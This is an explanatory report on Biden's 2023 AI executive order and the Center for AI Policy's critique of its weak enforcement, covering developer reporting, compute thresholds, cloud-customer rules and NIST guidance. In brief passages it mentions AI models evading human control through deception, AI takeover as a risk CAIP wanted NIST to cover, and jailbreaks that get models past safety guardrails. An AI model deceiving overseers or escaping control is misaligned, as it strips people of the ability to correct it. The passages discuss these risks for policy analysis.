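# Jason Green-Lowe and the Center for AI Policy on Biden's 2023 AI Executive Order

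## The order, the Center for AI Policy and its overall verdict

Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was the Biden administration's main policy on AI. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that sought laws against catastrophic risks from AI, criticized the order. Its executive director, the lawyer Jason Green-Lowe, thought the order's aims were sound but its enforcement was weak. CAIP later pressed Congress for binding rules on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

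### What the order covered

The order ran to roughly 20,000 words, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It was the longest executive order in history, according to Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered*. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with eight principles on safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. CAIP's criticism mainly concerns section 4, on safety and security, which gave federal departments a long list of tasks, many with deadlines of 90 to 270 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, had to write guidelines for red-teaming, structured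 tests in which experts try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. The Commerce Department had to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Other provisions covered foreign customers of American cloud companies, orders for synthetic DNA, and ways to label AI-generated content.

The reporting duty applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control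 through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous abilities. Until the Commerce Department settled on technical criteria, the order used a compute threshold, so the duty applied to models trained with more than a set number of operations (10²⁶ for most models).

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It does not add to the president's legal powers, so the Constitution or an existing statute must already permit whatever an agency is told to do. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, for the developers' reports. For the rules on cloud companies, he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency.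 He relied on a statute even for the purely advisory AI safety board, which he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish under a section of the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

Only Congress can create a federal crime, so a company that ignored the reporting duty would have risked only the penalties in existing statutes. Congress also controls spending. The Energy Department, for instance, had to carry out its plan for AI testing tools only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". Congress would also have had to pass a law to create a new regulator with the power to grant or refuse licenses for AI models.

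The order also did not cover all of the existing government. Its definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which the White House text only encourages to act. Brookings says executive orders commonly leave out independent financial regulators.

To bind private companies, an agency normally has to go through rulemaking, in which it proposes a regulation, takes public comment and adopts a final text. A president can order an agency to start this process, but a court can strike down the finished rule if it doesn't fit the statute behind it. Once adopted, a regulation is fairly durable, since repealing it usually takes another rulemaking. Any later president can revoke the order itself with a signature, as Trump did in January 2025. Green-Lowe gave this as a reason for concentrating on Congress when he looked back four months later.

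Observers disagreed about whether Biden had used too much of this power or too little. The GW Regulatory Studies Center wrote a week after the signing that the order drew on "the outer bounds of existing statutory authorities". Neil Chilson (2024), of the Abundance Institute, told a House committee the following March that the order placed new regulatory burdens on AI, and on software development generally, without authorization from Congress. CAIP's complaint was nearly the opposite. If Chilson was right about the law, an order with stronger enforcement would have been more vulnerable to a court challenge. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* traced the reliance on executive power to Congress's failure to agree on legislation.

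Biden said much the same at the ceremony. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (Biden, 2023), he called the order the most significant action any government had taken on AI safety, security and trust, but added, "we still need Congress to act." He planned to meet the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and a bipartisan group of legislators the next day. He then asked for privacy laws, but not for a law on testing powerful models. The privacy laws would limit the personal data that technology companies collect, especially from children and teenagers, and ban advertising targeted at children.

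He may have thought the order had already dealt with that. In the same speech, Biden said the order would make companies prove their most powerful systems were safe before allowing people to use them. Section 4.2 requires developers to hand over information, including test results, but it does not have officials approve or refuse releases. Anyone who knew the order only from the speech would have thought it much stricter than it was.

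### The Center for AI Policy and Jason Green-Lowe

CAIP was less than five months old when Biden signed the order. Green-Lowe recalled that it started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Its founder, Thomas Larsen, had done AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*. On 28 August, he presented the group to potential staff and donors. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) described its focus as building a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. CAIP had already proposed legislation for a federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced AI systems and hold emergency powers to shut down frontier development. The proposal also included strict liability for extreme harms, meaning that a developer would have to pay for them even if it had not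 been careless. Larsen wrote that CAIP openly cited concern about human extinction as its motive when talking to policymakers, and that it preferred to draft bills immediately rather than build influence for later.

The group had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year, and never more than ten. Its 501(c)(4) tax status allowed it to campaign for particular laws and candidates, whereas American charities may campaign for laws only within tight limits and may not campaign for candidates at all. CAIP stated its purpose in its lobbying registration, reproduced in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, as supporting legislation to mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose AI.

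The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) got its first funding from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It later described its supporters as mainly individuals, several of whom had made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds, and it kept their names private. It also acknowledged seed funding through an organization sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. CAIP refused money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware, though Tallinn was an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic. CAIP raised money easily in 2024 but ran out in 2025. Green-Lowe estimated that in 2024, recruiting one employee took him about 80 hours and raising that employee's salary for a year took about one hour.

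Green-Lowe joined CAIP as legislative director, responsible for drafting its bills. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010 and worked for small firms that represented people who had been injured, fired or evicted. The Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe* sums up his career as more than a decade as a product safety litigator and a compliance counselor for nonprofits. Litigation taught him how many loopholes can keep a law from working, and that forbidding something does not by itself stop it. Helping homeless shelters cope with federal funding rules taught him how much harm red tape can do. His criticism of the order comes from his experience as a litigator, which led him to look for what happens to a company that does not comply.

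Green-Lowe was probably not yet in charge of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) when Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Larsen (2023) signed a comment to the National AI Advisory Committee as CAIP's executive director on 18 October. The first dated document that gives Green-Lowe the title is *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA*, a press release of 14 December on the annual defense bill. He therefore took over at some point in those eight weeks, possibly before the signing.

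No statement from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) on the day the order was signed has been found. The earliest entry in its online press archive is the December release on the defense bill, so the group may have published something in October that the archive lacks. The fullest account of its view is an op-ed that Green-Lowe wrote for InsideSources, a service that supplies opinion articles to newspapers.

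### The op-ed's verdict

DC Journal published the article without a date. Green-Lowe writes that the order was "issued in October", without giving the year, and discusses what the administration should do "in the months to come". Both phrases best fit publication in November or December 2023. The byline gives his title as executive director, which also fits a date after Larsen's comment of 18 October.

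Green-Lowe opens by saying that the order "offers a thoughtful vision" but "falls short on key enforcement measures". He calls this shortfall a dangerous mistake because AI could cause many kinds of harm, from privacy violations, bias and plagiarism to threats to humanity's survival. He argues that even an apparently harmless system can add to these risks because the most advanced models are inherently dual use. An AI meant to design medicines could also design bioweapons, and one meant to help build websites could launch automated cyberattacks. He uses "dual use" more loosely than the order does. He infers the danger from a model's general power, while the order's definition also requires that the model perform strongly at dangerous tasks or be easy to modify so that it does.

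Green-Lowe approved of much of the order. He called NIST an excellent choice to develop the testing standards because of its record of working with private companies on technical questions. He also praised the provisions on synthetic DNA, under which labs could lose federal research money. But he found that some other provisions required reporting without setting a minimum safety standard, and that others told agencies only to consider acting.

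Others had similar doubts. Scientific American ran the headline "Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say, but Not Enough", and Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported on 1 November that experts saw unanswered questions about how the order could work in practice. CSIS also asked how the government would enforce it. Green-Lowe's article stands out because he goes through the provisions and names the sanction missing from each.

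In the article, Green-Lowe asks the White House to extend its approach to DNA to the other risks of advanced AI, but he never mentions Congress or calls for a statute. This is a gap in the argument, because Biden lacked the authority to grant some of the powers Green-Lowe found missing. CAIP made the case for legislation elsewhere. Before Biden signed the order, Larsen had told the advisory committee that companies should need a license to develop or deploy a new frontier model, and in April 2024 the group published a complete draft bill for legislators to adopt or adapt.

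Green-Lowe's remaining complaint is that the order moves too slowly. He writes in DC Journal that a leisurely pace might have suited a government new to the subject, but the Obama administration had released a major report on AI's dangers in 2016, and the Trump administration had ordered all agencies in 2020 to plan how to regulate their AI systems. He argues that the country could not "spend another four years writing advisory reports". Both dates are correct. The Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, and Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government, in December 2020.

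The two documents only partly support him. The 2016 report covered the benefits of AI as much as its dangers, and the 2020 order governed the agencies' own use of AI and placed no duties on developers. Neither was a study of frontier models, which were new in 2020 and did not exist in their present form in 2016. The documents show that AI was a familiar subject in Washington, but they are weaker evidence that officials had finished "exploring the dangers of advanced AI", as he put it.

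The speed of the technology gives him better support, and CAIP had given figures for it before the op-ed appeared. In his October comment, Larsen wrote that the computing power used to train advanced systems had grown about 4.2-fold a year over the previous decade, that large training runs cost $100 million, and that some projects were planning $1 billion runs for 2024. At that rate, the computing power used in training runs would have grown about three-hundredfold during four more years of advisory reports.

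## Reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models

The order mainly required AI developers to report information. Green-Lowe welcomed the reports but objected that companies did not have to run any tests or meet a minimum safety standard.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.1 of the order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce a guide to the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), advice on developing such systems securely, and benchmarks for measuring dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. NIST also had to set out procedures for red-teaming, especially of dual-use foundation models, and help provide facilities for it. Developers did not have to follow the guidance, and the order describes the red-teaming guidelines as a way "to enable" them to run tests.

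Section 4.2(a) was mandatory. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. The company had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training of such models, including how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and how the company guarded them
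- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixing weaknesses that the tests had found

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, even if they never trained a model. Section 4.2 dealt separately with cloud companies' foreign customers.

### The compute thresholds

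The order defines a dual-use foundation model partly by its capabilities, which a developer may not know until it has trained and tested the model. Computing power is an easier trigger for reporting because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

Section 4.2(b) set a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and one a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A computing cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, were linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

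At its theoretical peak, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the 10²⁶ operations that made a general model reportable. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take about 29 days. The cluster could reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes at peak. A cluster a tenth as large could still reach 10²⁶ operations in 116 days at peak. The company training the model would have had to report that run, even though the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster.

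*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this the "first living example" of a compute threshold. Green-Lowe's op-ed does not mention the thresholds. A year later, the Commerce Department asked for comments on a permanent reporting rule, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported computing power as an "interim and evolving threshold". That was close to the order's approach, since section 4.2(b) told the department to set its own technical conditions and keep updating them. Green-Lowe returned to the subject in December 2024 in "Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations". Its subtitle, as the Center lists it, says there is more science to be done but "it's not too early to start collecting reports ...".

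### Why Green-Lowe praised NIST

Green-Lowe called red-teaming critical to building safe AI because it helps find risks. He based his praise of NIST on its cybersecurity work. In DC Journal, he wrote that private companies had given detailed input on NIST's cybersecurity standards. The government now uses those standards to protect its agencies through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which standardizes the monitoring of cloud services.

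The comparison supports his choice of agency. Cloud companies follow the FedRAMP requirements, which use standards written by NIST, because they want to sell to federal agencies. But the order attached no such reward or penalty to NIST's guidelines on red-teaming. In March 2025, CAIP wrote to the White House budget office in support of AI testing in government procurement.

### No duty to test and no minimum standard

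Green-Lowe found it odd that the order did not require companies to red-team their high-risk models. As he read it, they only had to report the results of whatever tests they chose to run.

The order's wording supports Green-Lowe, more clearly for the period before NIST finished its guidance than for the period after. Until then, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no tests had no results to report. Once the guidance was ready, companies would have had to report a model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". That phrase appears in a list of things to report, and neither section requires a company to test anything. A lawyer could still argue that the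 phrase assumes every finished model goes through such tests, because a company cannot report performance in a test it never ran. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft regulation kept the reporting language and did not add a duty to test.

A reporting duty can still put some pressure on a company. Officials could have asked a developer about its tests, and a developer that had run none would have had to say so. But officials could not have blocked the model's release for that reason.

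Green-Lowe was also right about safety measures. Companies had to describe "any associated measures" they had taken to meet safety objectives, but the order did not define those objectives. A company could have complied in full by setting itself an easy goal, meeting it and reporting this truthfully. Sections 4.3 and 4.4 came closer to binding standards, but neither set a minimum standard for developers of frontier models. Under Section 4.3, officials were to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Under Section 4.4, the Secretary of Homeland Security was to recommend ways of regulating models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, including requirements for safety evaluations.

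### The limits of the Defense Production Act

Biden may not have had the power to do what Green-Lowe wanted. The Commerce Department relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which is quoted in the notice proposing the reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). Section 705 lets the president obtain information, require reports and records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony, as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the act. It is hard to derive a duty to run new tests or meet a safety standard from these powers to gather information. An ambitious administration might have used the power to inspect property to examine a model itself, but then the government would have been doing the testing, and it still could not have set a standard for the company to meet.

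Other critics thought even the reporting duty went too far. Charlie Bullock recounts in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that several prominent Republican officials called the use of the act unlawful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the act was an emergency statute that the government should not use in peacetime for purposes only loosely connected to defense production. Past practice gave these critics some support, since earlier administrations had used section 705 mainly for one-time surveys of particular industries, including the AI industry in 1994, whereas Biden wanted indefinite reporting.

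Bullock disagreed with them about the law, arguing that nothing in the act forbids a continuous survey and that Congress had widened the act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had also used the act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. He thought critics could reasonably call the reporting duty bad policy but would struggle to show it was illegal.

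Bullock's argument is convincing for reports, because section 705 expressly covers them. It would not have justified a presidential order requiring red-teaming or minimum safeguards. CAIP seems to have recognized that the legal basis was fragile. In its 2024 comment, the group supported the reporting rule but urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. It also suggested that the department mention critical infrastructure in the rule's background section, as the order and the act both do, which would have tied the rule more closely to the statute.

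### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department first collected reports through a mandatory survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS received information in response. The Defense Production Act makes such answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

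On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report each quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. BIS could have asked about anything bearing on a model's safety and reliability or on national security, not only the topics in the order. Bullock wrote that noncompliance could have brought civil and criminal penalties, which makes the reporting duty stronger than Green-Lowe's general complaint about weak enforcement might suggest.

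The draft raised the order's networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. It left biological models to a separate survey. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that would be an average of about 330 hours each.

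The AI companies that commented mostly wanted to adjust the rule. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw no adequate justification for quarterly reports and recommended annual ones. CAIP supported the quarterly schedule and thought reporting would cost very little compared with developing large models. It asked BIS to describe the required information more clearly and suggested an encrypted file-sharing system for the answers because they would contain sensitive material.

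The Center for AI Policy was warmer in its comment than Green-Lowe had been in his op-ed, and it praised BIS for a well-designed process. But it repeated his main point in a new form, warning that "reporting requirements are no guarantee that companies will act responsibly". It wanted the government to change companies' incentives, either by requiring safety measures or by clarifying who is liable for harm.

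The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Bullock had expected the department to adopt some version of it unless the next administration changed course. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but the Defense Production Act stayed in force, and BIS drew its power to use the act from a 2012 executive order. A willing administration could therefore still have tried to finish the rule. Trump instead scrapped the reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

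Axios reported that by July 2026, companies releasing powerful models faced export control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other. The month before, Amazon had raised a "jailbreaking" problem, in which users could trick a model into bypassing its safety guardrails. This eventually led to export controls on Anthropic. Biden's order had required companies to share test results on this kind of weakness.

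The reporting duty ended before it had much chance to apply to finished models. BIS acknowledged in September 2024 that the 10²⁶ threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the first model to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. While the order was in force, its duties mattered mainly for training plans, security and computing clusters. The loophole that Green-Lowe found in the red-teaming provision would have mattered more in 2025, when companies began to release models above the threshold.

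### NIST's guidance and voluntary testing

NIST released four draft documents on 29 April 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The most important for CAIP was the Generative AI Profile, a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. The draft lists 12 risks and more than 400 suggested actions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*. The risks included hate speech and easier access to information about weapons.

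On 13 May, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) responded with *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI*. The paper praises NIST's plan for global standards and its program to build benchmarks, which CAIP thought would help people compare models and find the riskiest ones. CAIP's main criticism was that NIST's 12 risks did not include takeover, in which AI systems permanently escape human control and pursue their own goals at people's expense.

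CAIP asked NIST to add the particular risks of AI agents, which act on their own, to the profile. It reasoned that a generative model that can write an essay can also write a strategic plan, and that better planning would soon make agents as common as chatbots. It also argued that agents would have large advantages over people even if they were no more intelligent, because they can copy themselves in minutes, read a library's worth of information in seconds and run on a few cents' worth of electricity.

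These advantages explain why agents could disrupt the economy, but they do not show that agents would try to take control. CAIP had a simpler argument available. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes the ability to evade human control through deception, so NIST had good reason to cover loss of control even if it doubted CAIP's forecast.

CAIP also thought a better profile would not be enough, because many companies would "recklessly choose to ignore" voluntary standards. It asked Congress to require developers to meet minimum safety standards, and its model legislation included mandatory licensing.

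NIST took longer to write guidelines for managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which were closer to what section 4.1 had asked for on red-teaming. CAIP commented on the first draft in September 2024, after the order's deadline. The guidelines were still in their second draft when CAIP proposed five changes in March 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP work*. Trump had already revoked the order by then, so the stricter form of red-team reporting, based on finished NIST guidance, probably never took effect.

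In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, access to major models before and after release. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This went further than the order, since government experts examined the model themselves. But a company could decline to take part, and the institute could not block a release. In November CAIP discussed the test results in an article, "Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails", and called on Congress to give the institute resources and formal authorization. By February 2025 CAIP was responding to reports of mass layoffs at the institute.

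### How well compute thresholds work in 2026

The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations remained in use after the order ended. California's SB 53 uses it to define a frontier model, according to the Center for Data Innovation, but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses similar language. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, one-tenth as high. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes computing power as the most common way for laws to define such models.

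Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training computation does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in lighter regulation, but the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, also expects some models above a fixed threshold not to need special attention. Some models below it may need attention because developers have found more efficient training methods or used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. A model can also become more capable by doing more computation each time it answers a question. BIS's proposed rule would not have counted this computation because it covered only training, including later fine-tuning.

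These gaps are hard to close. New York's law, for example, originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's language.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, with a median estimate of 81. It also forecasts that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover between six and 35 models a year, with a stable median of 14 to 16. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but it would stop covering older models even if they were still dangerous.

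A compute threshold is best defended as a way of choosing which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that the government monitor and test every model above a threshold, and restrict only those that the tests show to be dangerous. A harmless model above the threshold would then go through some testing but would not face a ban, though a dangerous model below it could still escape notice. Biden's order set a threshold but did not require tests of the models above it, so Green-Lowe's objection to the red-teaming provision also applies to the threshold, which needs required tests to be useful.

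## Cloud computing, instructions to agencies and the DNA exception

A company can train a large model on computers rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon. Sections 4.2(c) to 4.2(e) of the order covered American providers with foreign customers. Green-Lowe objected that the government would learn about these deals but could not stop them. He also thought the order too often told agencies only to consider acting, and he cited its provisions on synthetic DNA as a better model.

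### What cloud companies had to report

Section 4.2(c) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose regulations on "infrastructure as a service", in which customers run their own software on a provider's processors, storage and networks. An American provider would have to identify any foreign customer that used its machines to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks, and report the training run. Until the department set its own criteria, a run counted only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster large enough to be reportable under section 4.2(b).

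Customers could have avoided this by renting through a foreign middleman. The order therefore told Commerce to make providers cut off any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same information. Under section 4.2(d), resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their addresses, payment methods and IP addresses. Section 4.2(e) let the department use all the president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to carry out these two subsections.

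In DC Journal, Green-Lowe wrote that providers would have to report the computing power they exported, but that Biden's framework had "no mechanism to block such sales". He overstated the reporting duty, which covered only very large training runs.

### Falcon 180B

Green-Lowe's example was Falcon 180B, a language model that the United Arab Emirates had trained on computers rented from Amazon Web Services. He warned that no law prevented China or Iran from renting computers to build the next such model. He was right about China, because American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips but not remote access to them. American sanctions already barred companies from selling most services to Iran, however, so he was probably wrong about that country.

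The model has 180 billion parameters and its training data came to 3.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), according to Zawya's *UAE's Falcon 180B breaks boundaries*. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 26 times below the order's threshold. The cluster was also too small. It had up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision normally used for training. Together they could perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, nearly 80 times less than the order's threshold for clusters. Even at full speed, they would have needed about two and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

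Amazon would therefore not have had to report Falcon. Green-Lowe's example supports a lower threshold, which he did not ask for, better than it supports a power to block sales. The developers also published the model's weights, so people in China or Iran could download Falcon without renting computers to train it.

### Could Commerce have blocked a sale?

The emergency powers act allows a president to prohibit transactions, but section 4.2(e) lets Commerce use the act's powers only for the purposes of sections 4.2(c) and 4.2(d). Those sections mainly concern reports and identity checks, so section 4.2(e) does not seem to answer Green-Lowe's objection. A lawyer could reply that section 4.2(c) also gives a wider purpose, addressing foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, but a general ban on training powerful models would have been hard to justify under that purpose.

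Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, gave Commerce a clearer power by authorizing two "special measures" against foreign hackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule that implemented both orders, set out how Commerce would use these measures. The department could prohibit or restrict the accounts of a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or of selling services that others used for them. It could do the same to customers in a whole country if a significant number of people there used or sold the services in this way.

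Before imposing a measure, Commerce would have had to investigate, consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business. The measure would have taken effect 30 days after Commerce published its decision. A Chinese company with no record of hacking could have trained a powerful model without meeting the test for individual customers, but the country-wide measure was more promising because China might well have qualified.

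Green-Lowe was right about the AI provisions of Biden's order, but he overlooked a power that Commerce already had. The proposed rule was also stronger than his phrase "tepid enforcement mechanisms" suggests, because a provider could have faced civil or criminal penalties for failing to report a training run it knew or should have known about.

### CAIP's comment and the fate of the rule

Commerce published the proposal on 29 January 2024, one day after the deadline. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet address, and verify the identity of foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security compared these requirements to the "know your customer" rules in other industries. Providers could choose their own verification methods, and the department could exempt those that followed good security practices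 to deter abuse.

In its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) objected that the rule focused on providers' formal policies and contained few ways to check whether providers followed them. CAIP proposed that providers submit a small random sample of cases each year, showing how they had applied their policies to real customers. This check would have taken little work, although the Commerce Department would have had to make sure that providers chose the cases at random.

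CAIP also wanted reports on foreign customers whose use of cloud computing was likely to make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The proposal it was commenting on covered only models that could help with cyberattacks. As a legal basis for the addition, CAIP suggested the national emergency over weapons of mass destruction that an earlier president had declared in Executive Order 12938. In its summary of the comment, CAIP does not ask for a new power to block sales, the lack of which Green-Lowe had complained about in the op-ed.

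*Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommended going ahead only with the identity checks for now, because Commerce had not clearly explained what risks the monitoring of AI training would address. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* argues that cutting off Chinese users of cloud services would bring limited benefits, push those users toward foreign suppliers and reduce what the United States can see of China's AI work. This is a serious objection to Green-Lowe's position, since a customer that Commerce bans no longer appears in an American provider's reports.

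Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have adopted the identity checks.

The gap that Green-Lowe described was still open in 2026. In June, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill to stop China from renting chips it could not buy, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, so its reporting provision was weaker than the one in Biden's order.

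Commerce went much further in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on remote access through data centers in third countries. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, restricts chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already served such companies had 90 days to get a license.

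The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so about 2,400 of them reach the threshold. Falcon's cluster would have scored about 20 million. A data center abroad that offered the same cluster to a Chinese company would come under the 2026 rule, although Falcon's training run was far too small for Biden's reporting duty. The United Arab Emirates is not under an arms embargo, so this control would not have applied to Falcon.

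### "Consider initiating a rulemaking"

Green-Lowe also complained that the order directed agencies to "consider initiating a rulemaking" when it should have told them to take urgent action. The phrase appears three times in the order's section 5.1, which is about attracting foreign AI experts. The State Department had to consider new criteria for its Exchange Visitor Skills List, which determines whether some visitors on J-1 exchange visas must return home for two years. It also had to consider letting more students and researchers renew their visas without leaving the country. The Department of Homeland Security had to consider making it easier for experts and their spouses to become permanent residents.

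None of this concerns the safety of AI models. Section 4, on safety, never uses the phrase, though it asks the council that writes federal purchasing rules to "consider amending" them to take account of guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Most of its instructions use "shall" and give officials a deadline.

Green-Lowe also overstated the weakness of the immigration provisions. He wrote that State Department officials only had to consider helping to attract technical talent. But section 5.1 told the department to take steps to speed up visa processing, and to set up a program to find and attract top AI talent overseas if the law and its budget allowed. On deepfake videos, he said Commerce only had to survey the available tools. Section 4.5 required guidance as well as a survey, but he was right that it placed no duty on the people who make deepfakes or the companies whose tools they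 use.

The soft instructions also produced results. In December 2024, the State Department's *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024) updated the skills list for the first time in 15 years. Bloomberg Law's *US Plans Exchange Visa Skills List Update Tied to AI Order* (2024) linked the update to Biden's order. Homeland Security, which the order had told to continue modernizing the H-1B visa for skilled workers, issued a final rule that took effect on 17 January 2025, according to the Institute for Progress' *Biden Administration's actions on international STEM talent*. The cloud provision was much firmer, saying that Commerce "shall" propose regulations, but the department never finished the ones it proposed. Still, Biden could have ordered the State Department to propose new visa rules, just as he ordered Commerce to propose cloud rules.

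Section 4.3(a)(iv) is the best counterexample to Green-Lowe's complaint, because it instructed agencies to move from advice to regulation. Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, into safety guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate agencies' work to "develop and take steps" to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory. This schedule was too slow for agencies to complete a rulemaking before the order was revoked. If Homeland Security finished on time in late April 2024, the 240 days ended in late December, about four weeks before the revocation. The rules would also have bound power companies and water utilities, not the developers of the models they used.

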